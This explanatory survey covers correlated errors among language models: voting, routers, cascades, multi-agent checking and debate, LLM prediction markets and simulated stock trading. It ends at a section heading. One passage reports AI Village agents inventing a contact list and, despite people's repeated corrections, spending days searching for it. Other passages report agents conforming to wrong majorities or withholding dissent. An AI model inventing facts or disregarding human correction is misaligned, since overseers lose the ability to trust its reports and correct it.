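| Whether to trust an answer that several models give | How often those models are wrong together | No |
| Which model to add as a second check | How often each candidate catches the first model's errors | No |
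| Whether a judge model grades fairly | How often it accepts wrong answers from each model, checked against verified answers | No |
| Whether training models separately would reduce shared failure | Agreement that remains after allowing for difficulty, in a varied group of models | Yes |

A user who consults several models needs to know how often they fail together, whatever the cause. In the example with easy and hard questions, three models are all wrong on 21% of questions, compared with 6.4% if difficulty didn't vary and their errors were independent. A majority vote is right 57% of the time, less often than a single model, which is right 60% of the time. Yet controlling perfectly for difficulty would leave no excess correlation.

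*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question on Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of the gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote, but whatever the cause, a person who took unanimous or near-unanimous agreement as proof would have been misled.

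A regulator who wants to know whether more developers would make failures less correlated needs to know why existing models fail on the same questions. New developers won't help if a question is hard for any conceivable model, but a model trained differently might help if existing models fail because they learned from the same text. Answers from the existing models can't separate these cases, but answers from people can help. For example, Toups and colleagues easily labelled the faces on which three commercial systems had failed.

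## Combining 67 language models by voting and routing

A developer with access to several language models can combine them with a vote, a router or a cascade. In a vote, every model answers and the system returns the most common answer. A router sends each question to whichever model seems most likely to get it right. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system uses a stronger, more expensive model only if the cheap model's confidence in its answer seems low.

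Whichever method the developer uses, the final answer is one that some model gave. If every model is wrong, the final answer must be wrong too. So if β is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every model is wrong, no vote, router or cascade can be right more often than 1 − β. An ideal router, which would find a right answer whenever any model had one, would reach this limit. The most that combining models can add to the accuracy of the best single model is therefore

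maximum gain = (share of questions the best model gets wrong) − β

If the best model misses 16% of questions and all the models together miss 5%, the gain can't exceed 11 percentage points.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, credits this limit to earlier work on combining classifiers and turns it into a test that requires only one set of questions with known answers and every model's results on them. A router isn't worth building if even an ideal one would gain less than it costs to run. The limit doesn't cover systems that can return something no member gave, such as the average of a crowd's guesses or a new answer that an aggregator writes from several drafts.

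### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal β

Developers often look at the error correlation between pairs of models to decide whether combining them is worthwhile. Chen shows that for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of questions. If the questions fall into four equal groups, the errors could follow either of these patterns:

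| Group of questions | Models that are wrong, pattern A | Models that are wrong, pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Second quarter | 1 and 2 | Only 1 |
| Third quarter | 1 and 3 | Only 2 |
| Fourth quarter | 2 and 3 | Only 3 |

In both patterns, any two models are wrong together on exactly a quarter of the questions, as independence predicts (0.5 × 0.5). Checking the models two at a time would therefore show no correlation and no difference between the patterns. But β is 0 in pattern A and 25% in pattern B.

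A low β doesn't guarantee that voting works, either. In pattern A, an ideal router would always be right, but a majority vote is right on only 25% of the questions. In pattern B, no method can be right on more than 75%, and a majority vote reaches that limit.

Predicting β from pairwise correlations requires an assumption about groups of more than two models. A common one is that each question's difficulty comes from a bell curve and that each model adds its own random variation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses this assumption to calculate how accurate a vote can become. For example, if each model errs 20% of the time and the models' underlying performance has a correlation of 0.5, a vote among an unlimited number of them still errs about 12% of the time.

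Under the bell-curve assumption, however, every model has some chance on every question, so β falls towards zero as the pool grows. Real questions may not be like that. Suppose 5% of questions defeat every model, and on the rest each model errs independently 10% of the time. With m models,

β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ᵐ

This is about 6% with two models and 5.1% with three, and it never falls below 5%. A bell-curve prediction that matches the correlations between pairs would be exactly right for two models but increasingly overoptimistic as the pool grows.

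### Tests on 67 models

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models. The main test used 330 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, which is not multiple-choice. All 67 models failed 17 of the problems, so β was 5.2%. The bell-curve prediction based on the correlations between all pairs of models was 2.3%. A simpler prediction based only on the average correlation matched the actual rate for pairs of models, but the actual rate rose to about 2.5 times the prediction for the full pool.

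This gap is easy to exaggerate by using the wrong correlation. The prediction should be based on the correlation between models' underlying performance, which averaged 0.78. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the correlation between right-or-wrong marks, which was only 0.53, and so put β at 32 times the predicted rate.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval for β |
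|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% | up to 3% |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

Seventeen problems are not many, and a few bad ones could change the result. If the answer key is wrong, or the grading program rejects a correct answer because of its format, every model fails that problem. If this had happened on five of the 17 problems, β would be 3.6%. Chen also left out versions of the models designed for extended reasoning, which would probably solve some of the remaining problems. Grading errors are less likely in the programming test, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the same grading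 program. But that test had only five problems that every model failed.

The last two rows of the table come from one set of graduate-level science questions, GPQA-Diamond. When the questions had answer options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, and all 18 got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. For the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

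Guessing explains much of the difference. With four options, the chance that 52 models guessing at random would all be wrong is about three in ten million (0.75⁵²). So β can be near zero on a multiple-choice test even if no model can solve some of the questions. The smaller pool may also have raised β in the free-response version.

The free-response result also depends on how the answers are graded. Five language models judged the answers by majority vote. β would have been 24.1% if an answer had counted as correct only when all five judges accepted it, and 3.8% if one judge's approval had been enough. So β was above zero under every rule, but its size is very uncertain.

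### Why routers gained almost nothing

Even where β leaves plenty of room for improvement, a router must predict which model will answer correctly before seeing any answers. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models and a mix of fairly easy questions. The best single model scored 92.3%, and an ideal router would have scored 96.7%. On questions held back from training, a simple text classifier scored 90.6% and the best single model scored 90.1%, a difference well within chance. Two more elaborate classifiers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth router, GPT-5 mini, was given each question and a description of every model's strengths, but it gained nothing because it chose the best overall model every time.

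In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with 21 routers and five benchmarks. The best routers scored between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points below an ideal router, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the top methods looks up the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

Lu and colleagues argue that routers fall short because they mostly learn which models are good overall. That is enough for easy questions, which nearly any strong model can answer, but not for hard questions that only a few models get right, since those models often don't have the best averages. In one benchmark with nine models, questions that at most three of them answered correctly made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and an ideal router.

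Lucky answers could also inflate the ideal router's score, since no router can predict luck. To check this, Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per model and counted a model as correct only if most were right. This closed only about 7% of the gap, so luck was not the main reason for it. Ten times as much training data, together with larger and better-trained text encoders, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest letting routers see the beginning of each model's attempt.

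Routing helps somewhat when the questions cover many subjects. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routers on 33 models and 21 datasets. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best router there averaged 71.9%, compared with 68.0% for the best single model and 91.6% for an ideal router. Choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight would have scored 73.1%. The best router therefore got most of the benefit of matching models to subjects, but very little of the benefit of matching them to individual questions.

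### What cascades save

Cascades have a different purpose, mostly to save money. Chen paired GPT-5 nano, which was right 74.8% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.8, which was right 92.1%. The cascade sampled five answers from the cheap model and consulted the strong one if those answers differed too much.

Suppose the developer wants 84% accuracy, which is 9.2 points above the cheap model's. Sending every question to the strong model would add 17.3 points, so a developer choosing questions at random would have to send 53% of them (9.2/17.3). A developer who could spot the cheap model's errors perfectly would have to send only 10% (9.2/92.1). The real cascade fell between these extremes. It was about 11 points more accurate than random sending at the same cost, and this advantage almost disappeared when Chen added enough noise to make the confidence signal useless.

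The cascade fails when the cheap model makes the same mistake five times, because the answers then agree and the cascade never calls the strong model. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of one model share most of their error, so this could happen often on some kinds of question.

### Diverse groups of equally good models

Adding variety alone reduced accuracy in Chen's voting experiments. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from the pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

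The result changed when the models were closer in quality. Chen took six models that each scored between 74% and 86.5% on a hard multiple-choice test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three from the best model, and the mixed group stayed ahead in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that mixing helps most when the models are about equally good, although Chen describes the benefit as supported rather than established, and only for one kind of task.

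### When adding agents stops helping

In *Don't Always Pick*, all votes go to one place. Some other systems arrange agents in layers, with each agent in a higher layer combining reports from several below. Large teams need layers because a language model can read only so much text at once. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) worked out when extra layers help.

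They measure an agent's edge, meaning how much more often than chance it is right on a yes-or-no question. If three independent agents are each right 52% of the time, a majority of them is right 53% of the time, so voting multiplies a small edge by 1.5. Two things reduce this gain. With probability ρ, all three agents give the same answer and the vote adds nothing. Messages between layers also lose information, so that only a share γ of the edge survives. For groups of three, each layer therefore multiplies a small edge by

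γ[ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ)]

Suppose the next layer misreads 5% of votes, so γ is 0.9. If ρ is 0.4, roughly the correlation between Chen's different models, each layer multiplies the edge by 1.17 and accuracy improves. If ρ is 0.8, the correlation between repeated answers from one model, the multiplier is 0.99 and each layer moves the team's accuracy slightly closer to chance.

Even in the first case, accuracy levels off at about 94% with those figures, because messages keep introducing errors. If individual agents are already right more than 94% of the time, adding layers makes the team less accurate.

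A team also uses more computing than a single agent, since each layer of this kind triples the number of agents at the bottom. If tripling a single agent's computing multiplies its edge by more than 1.17, the extra computing is better used on the single agent. Liu and colleagues tested their formulas only in simulations built on the same assumptions, including a single ρ for the whole team.

Experiments with real models suggest the same thing. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that agents' outputs became more similar, on average, as teams grew. Teams whose agents had varied personas produced less similar outputs and succeeded more often than uniform teams. However, similar wording is only a rough indicator of shared error, as Bara's experiment with reworded reports showed.

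### Training models to fail on different cases

If existing models fail together, developers could try to train new ones that don't. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They use training each model on a separate dataset as their benchmark. If three models trained that way each have a 20% chance of misjudging a particular applicant, the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

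When models share training data, whether adding more models helps depends on why they err. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group of qualified people whom a model can recognize only if its training data includes one of them. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and then every model trained on it may reject everyone in the group. Training 50 models instead of one doesn't help, but a dataset of 5,000 people reduces the chance to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, no training method can avoid the need for more data.

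Other errors come from random choices during training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Here, retraining on the same data with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues give a guarantee for training methods with an unusual kind of stability: if the random choices stay the same, replacing the dataset changes the prediction for any given person with probability at most r. If one training run misjudges a person with probability q, then k runs on the same data all misjudge that person with probability at most

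(2q + √r)ᵏ

This holds for at least a share 1 − √r of possible datasets. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.01, three runs all fail at most 2.7% of the time on at least 90% of datasets. Surprisingly, stability across datasets thus leads to variety across training runs, but achieving that stability takes a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data among the models unless developers want the stability for its own sake.

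Dividing the data usually makes each model somewhat less accurate, so a bank that cares only about its own error rate would train on all of it, even if applicants would be better off with several slightly worse models that made different mistakes. The theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments. They note that a shared base model would add another source of shared error, which retraining only the later stages might not remove.

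### Agents that check each other's work

Companies often have one agent check another's work or several agents do the same task and compare results. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian AI research organization Gradient Institute, warns that agreement between agents with similar training may only mean that they share a mistake. It advises companies to test agreement before trusting it and to treat unanimity on unusual or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. It also recommends checks that work differently, such as human review, fixed rules and judge models with a different training history.

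Researchers at the institute also wrote a framework for Australia's industry department, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), published in August 2026. The government funded it but says that it does not commit the government to any course of action. The framework advises organizations to:

- find out which agents share a base model, training data or style of prompt, and vary them where agents vote or check each other;
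- hide agents' first answers from one another and change the order in which they contribute;
- have one agent argue against the majority;
- compare the final result with the user's original request, not just with each agent's own instructions.

Both documents rely on Kim and colleagues' evidence that models share mistakes. The evidence is a good reason to distrust agreement among models, but it includes models from different developers, so it doesn't show that varying the models solves the problem.

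Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the advice more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheap model from a third developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

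The evidence is clearer that models are too lenient towards their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, even after adjusting for how lenient the model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

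A mixed group can still fail badly if its members take each other's claims as evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organize an event. While looking for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list.

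But a model can usefully check its own work if it gets new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can compare several attempts at a task, look up the source of a disputed claim or redo a calculation. It can also follow a checklist that people have written from past failures, which may catch a requirement that every attempt missed. In the AI Village case, opening the file would have shown that it was empty.

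## Prediction markets and forecasts made by copies of one model

Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, so people who need one often pool many opinions. In a forecasting tournament, each participant states a probability and the organizers combine them, usually by taking the median. In a prediction market, participants trade shares that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share costs 70 cents, people expect to profit by buying if they think the event is more than 70% likely and by selling if they think it is less likely, so the price serves as the market's estimate of the probability. Both methods work best when some participants' estimates are too high and others' are too low.

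Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, raised the hope that language models could replace the human participants. They compared the median forecast of 12 models with that of a crowd of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models' median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

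With 31 questions, the study could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, which is more than the gap between the models and someone who always answers 50%. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd of models that included it. The forecasts also tended to be too high, averaging 57% although only 45% of the events happened, and taking the median doesn't remove an error the models share. In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became more accurate after seeing the human median, but averaging each model's original forecast with the human median was more accurate still.

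### AI forecasting since 2024

The best AI forecasters have since improved. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bot team finished 1.25 points behind, too little to distinguish from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. Correlated errors could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that the larger teams included weaker bots.

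The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several AI systems now match superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. Dominus (2026) adds in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with some questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, reliably beat that price.

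Models without access to news do much worse. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to forecast events on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. On a larger set of questions, the market's Brier score was half that of the models' average forecast, even when Douven used the market's price from the date the newest models' training data ended. Douven argues that this doesn't contradict Schoenegger and colleagues, because traders who react to news and to each other are harder to match than a tournament crowd.

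Douven also trained a simple formula to weight the 15 models, which improved the score to 0.241. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less correlated with the others' (a correlation of 0.48), and were almost unrelated to individual accuracy. With only 15 models, this pattern could be due to chance, but the theory of crowds predicts it.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models from different companies research and forecast all 104 matches. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Independent experts would often pick the same favourites too, so this agreement doesn't show how much error the models share.

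### How an automated market maker sets prices

A market with few traders may have no one to sell to a willing buyer. The economist Robin Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. If traders hold q₁ shares in one answer and q₂ in the other, the program calculates

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the first answer is

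p₁ = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b = 100 and no shares sold, a share in each answer costs 50 cents. Buying 50 shares in the first answer costs $28 and raises its price to 62 cents. Each further share costs more, so a trader who believes the answer is 80% likely to be right does best by buying until the price reaches 80 cents.

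Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested language-model traders with this market maker, setting b = 100, in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Each agent started with $100, saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence exceeded the price, it spent a fraction of its money equal to the difference.

Suppose the first agent is 95% confident in a wrong answer priced at 50 cents. It spends $45 and raises the price to 68 cents. If two more agents make the same mistake with the same confidence, the price rises to 80 cents. But if the second agent is 95% confident in the right answer, which now costs only 32 cents, it spends $63 and lowers the price of the wrong answer to 36 cents. Agents can expect a large profit from betting against a price they think is wrong, but this corrects the price only if some agent disagrees with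 the others.

### Ten copies in one market

Begin and colleagues built most of their markets from copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The agents traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and chose between one right and one wrong answer. Each trial had 50 questions, with three rounds of trading per question.

In markets where other agents had instructions to bet against the truth, the error correlation ρ between honest agents was about 0.70, which makes ten honest agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. ρ was between 0.60 and 0.68 in all-honest markets, and 0.59 when copies answered separately without seeing a price. Seeing the same price may therefore have added a little to the correlation, but most of it was present without a shared price.

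Adding agents didn't help. The last column shows how often a majority vote would be right if each agent were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent:

| Agents | Market accuracy | Effective number of judges | Majority vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.4 | 84% |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.5 | 90% |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.4 | 97% |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.5 | over 99% |

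Begin and colleagues also compared four model families of similar size. The average ρ between copies of the same model was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Between models from different families, ρ was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. This is an improvement over copies of one model, but at this correlation even an unlimited number of agents would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones.

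### What preference optimization changes

Developers usually train a base model on example answers, then on preferences from people or a reward model. In direct preference optimization, the model is trained on pairs of answers, one marked as better. This makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, while penalizing large departures from the starting model.

To isolate the effect of this step, Begin and colleagues compared published versions of the same model from just before and after it. One pair, Tulu 3, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the other comes from researchers at Princeton.

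| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

The Princeton pair shows the largest jump, but its first version was barely better than chance, and random guesses are uncorrelated. The Tulu results are more convincing because each pair differs only in the preference step, so that step almost certainly caused the increase in ρ. The experiment had no comparison model that received the same amount of some other training, so it doesn't show whether the preferences themselves were responsible.

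It is less clear that the increase is harmful. Among copies of one model, ρ mainly reflects how consistently the model answers a given question. Suppose a model's favoured answer is right on 70% of questions. If the model always gives that answer, ρ is 1 and every copy is right 70% of the time. If it gives the favoured answer only 80% of the time, ρ falls to 0.32 and each copy is right 62% of the time. A majority vote among many copies still picks the favoured answer almost every time, so the crowd is right on about 70% of questions in both cases. A rise in ρ can therefore mean that individual copies have become as accurate as the crowd already was.

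Monoculture is a greater worry if preference optimization also makes different companies' models favour the same wrong answers. Begin and colleagues did not compare models from different developers before and after preference optimization. Goel and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training, which is more direct evidence, but they did not isolate the effect of preference training.

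### Temperature and assigned roles

For the same reason, making the output more random is a poor remedy. Random mistakes make copies less alike without giving any of them new information. When Begin and colleagues raised Llama's temperature setting from 0.3 to 1.0, ρ fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. At 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21 and accuracy to 62%. A market whose agents had a range of temperatures was right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for one whose agents all had the same temperature.

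Assigning each of ten agents a different role, such as skeptic or domain expert, worked better. It lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44, making the ten agents worth about two independent ones. Accuracy was 73% with roles and 70% without, but the difference could be due to chance.

All these results come from models that are small by current standards, the largest having 70 billion parameters. TruthfulQA may inflate ρ because its wrong answers are misconceptions that models are likely to have read. Its questions also concern known facts, and the agents could not look anything up, whereas traders in real markets gain an advantage by finding information that others lack. The agents were nearly always 90% to 100% confident, and the fixed betting rule turned that overconfidence into large bets.

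### Errors on real forecasting questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions about real events, settled between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent judges. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

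This correlation doesn't measure shared bias, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all the models face the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen, and each answers 50%, give or take about 10 points at random. Both are roughly 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The correlation of 0.77 shows that averaging the three models removes little error, but much of the remaining error may come from events that nobody could have foreseen. Spiro says human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research, not from these questions.

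All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. Schoenegger and colleagues had found that older models also overestimated.

Spiro then looked for signs that this bias had spread to people. For 179 questions open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts just before the launch with those about three months later. The crowd had tended to move towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the eventual outcomes. After adjusting for the outcomes, Spiro found that the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the way towards the models, which was not statistically significant.

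The test was too weak to rule out an influence. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 7%. The forecasts came from 2025 models and may have differed from what ChatGPT told people in early 2023. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, and probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

Spiro compared biases across five subjects. Before ChatGPT, people's biases closely tracked the models' (a correlation of 0.87). On technology questions, for example, both overestimated by 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but there were only 16 of these technology questions, and people and models would both look biased if few of the predicted technologies arrived on time. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, but the change could easily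 have been due to chance.

### Whether debate beats a plain vote

Agents in a prediction market see only each other's effect on the price. In multi-agent debate, they read each other's answers and reasons, then revise their own over several rounds. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five copies of a model with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests:

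| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's whole gap between voting and debate comes from one arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two methods were level on the other six tests. Longer debates generally did worse than short ones.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. The agent hears from four copies of itself and adds a ball for each answer. On average, 2.4 of the new balls are for the right answer, so the expected share is (6 + 2.4)/(10 + 4), which is still 60%. A single debate may move agents towards or away from the right answer, but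 the average effect is zero.

Debate can remove the benefit of voting. If agents talk until they all agree, and each is still right only 60% of the time, then the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

The proof assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate improves beliefs on average if agents state their confidence, give more weight to confident answers, and are more confident when they are right. Debate also works better when agents have different things to contribute. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that discussion made forecasts about 4% more accurate in groups of different models but no more accurate in groups of copies of one model.

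### When agents keep quiet

A discussion can only correct a mistaken majority if the agents who disagree speak up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out how much silence a group can afford. In their model, an agent who disagrees with the majority publicly goes along with it with probability c, and then privately adopts its answer with probability a. Agents who speak their minds cause a net correction at rate γ. When nearly everyone is wrong, the few who are right gain ground only if (1 − c)γ exceeds ca, or

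c < γ/(γ + a)

For example, with γ = 0.3 and a = 0.2, discussion can rescue the group if dissenters keep quiet less than 60% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on problems where each agent held different clues and the group had to pool them. Once withholding passed a certain level, discussion helped less as agents withheld more clues. Agents withheld less when told to be honest and more when told to value cohesion. The pattern also held on two of three outside benchmarks.

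Models that reason before answering withheld less, but also privately adopted the majority's answer more often and mostly shared clues that supported their own view. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. The agents' "private" answers came from separate, confidential queries, which may not reveal what a model would do in other circumstances.

Estimates of how often agents conform vary widely. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models seven identical wrong answers from supposed peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13% of the time, or 7% when told to reason step by step, compared with 32% for people in a classic experiment. But *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that, after several earlier rounds of discussion, one Llama model had a conformity rate of 70% when facing a majority of six and 33% when facing a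 majority of three.

Soffer and colleagues' models also adopted the wrong answer more often when told that the peers belonged to their own model family (16% of the time) than when told they belonged to another (7%). Averaged over several kinds of label, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 17% to 21% when a single peer from outside the group gave the right answer. Adding a different company's model as a dissenter could therefore increase conformity if the agents know which model gave each answer, though step-by-step reasoning removed most of these group effects in the study.

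An agent that gives in to a group may not have changed its mind. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), after a unanimous group had talked models into a wrong answer, researchers could still detect in the models' internal activity the intermediate fact that led to their original answer. One small Qwen model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid it. Recording each agent's first answer before the discussion and keeping it in view could therefore preserve dissent that the final vote would miss.

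## Simulated stock markets with language-model traders

Unlike a prediction market contract, a share has no date when it pays out based on a known answer, so its price can stay wrong for as long as traders keep making the same mistake. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) let language models trade an invented share. The researchers set its true value, so they could measure the error in its price in every round. The models made the price more accurate when they had good information, and much less accurate when they all read the same misleading commentary.

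### Splitting a trade into two parts

Ross and colleagues divide every trade into a part that corrects the price and a remainder:

trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

Here λ is how much more a trader buys for each extra dollar of underpricing. The researchers estimate it by fitting a straight line to the trader's orders. The remainder is whatever the line doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a headline or a shortage of cash. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since reacting to a headline can be sensible.

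In their model, the price moves each round by the traders' average push. Suppose the share is worth $120, its price is $100 and λ is 0.3, so the correcting part of each trade pushes the price up by $6. If an optimist adds $4 and a pessimist subtracts $4, the price still rises by $6. But if a negative headline makes both of them subtract $8, the price falls by $2, even though the share was already underpriced. Adding traders who have read the same headline doesn't help, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

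A market also differs from a crowd of guessers in that each round starts from the last round's price. If a shared remainder of −$6 persists, the price stops rising while it is still $20 too low, because the correcting push of 0.3 × $20 = $6 then cancels the remainder. The lasting error is the shared remainder divided by λ, so it is smaller when traders respond more strongly to mispricing.

### More capable models traded more alike

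In the first experiment, seven models responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between value and price, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

The correlation was higher in pairs of models with greater average ability, whether measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even an unlimited number of models reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent traders.

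Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with exam questions, but this one may have a simpler explanation. Weaker models' answers may contain more random noise, which lowers the correlation between models even if they share the same tendencies. A higher temperature setting had the same effect in Begin and colleagues' experiment. Averaging five answers reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

Sharing a developer made no detectable difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated failures, but their data can't support that conclusion. They list ability scores for eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any seven of them include only three same-developer pairs. A sizeable effect could easily be missed with so few. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they provide less evidence for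 the trend with ability than 21 independent observations would.

### More model traders, better prices

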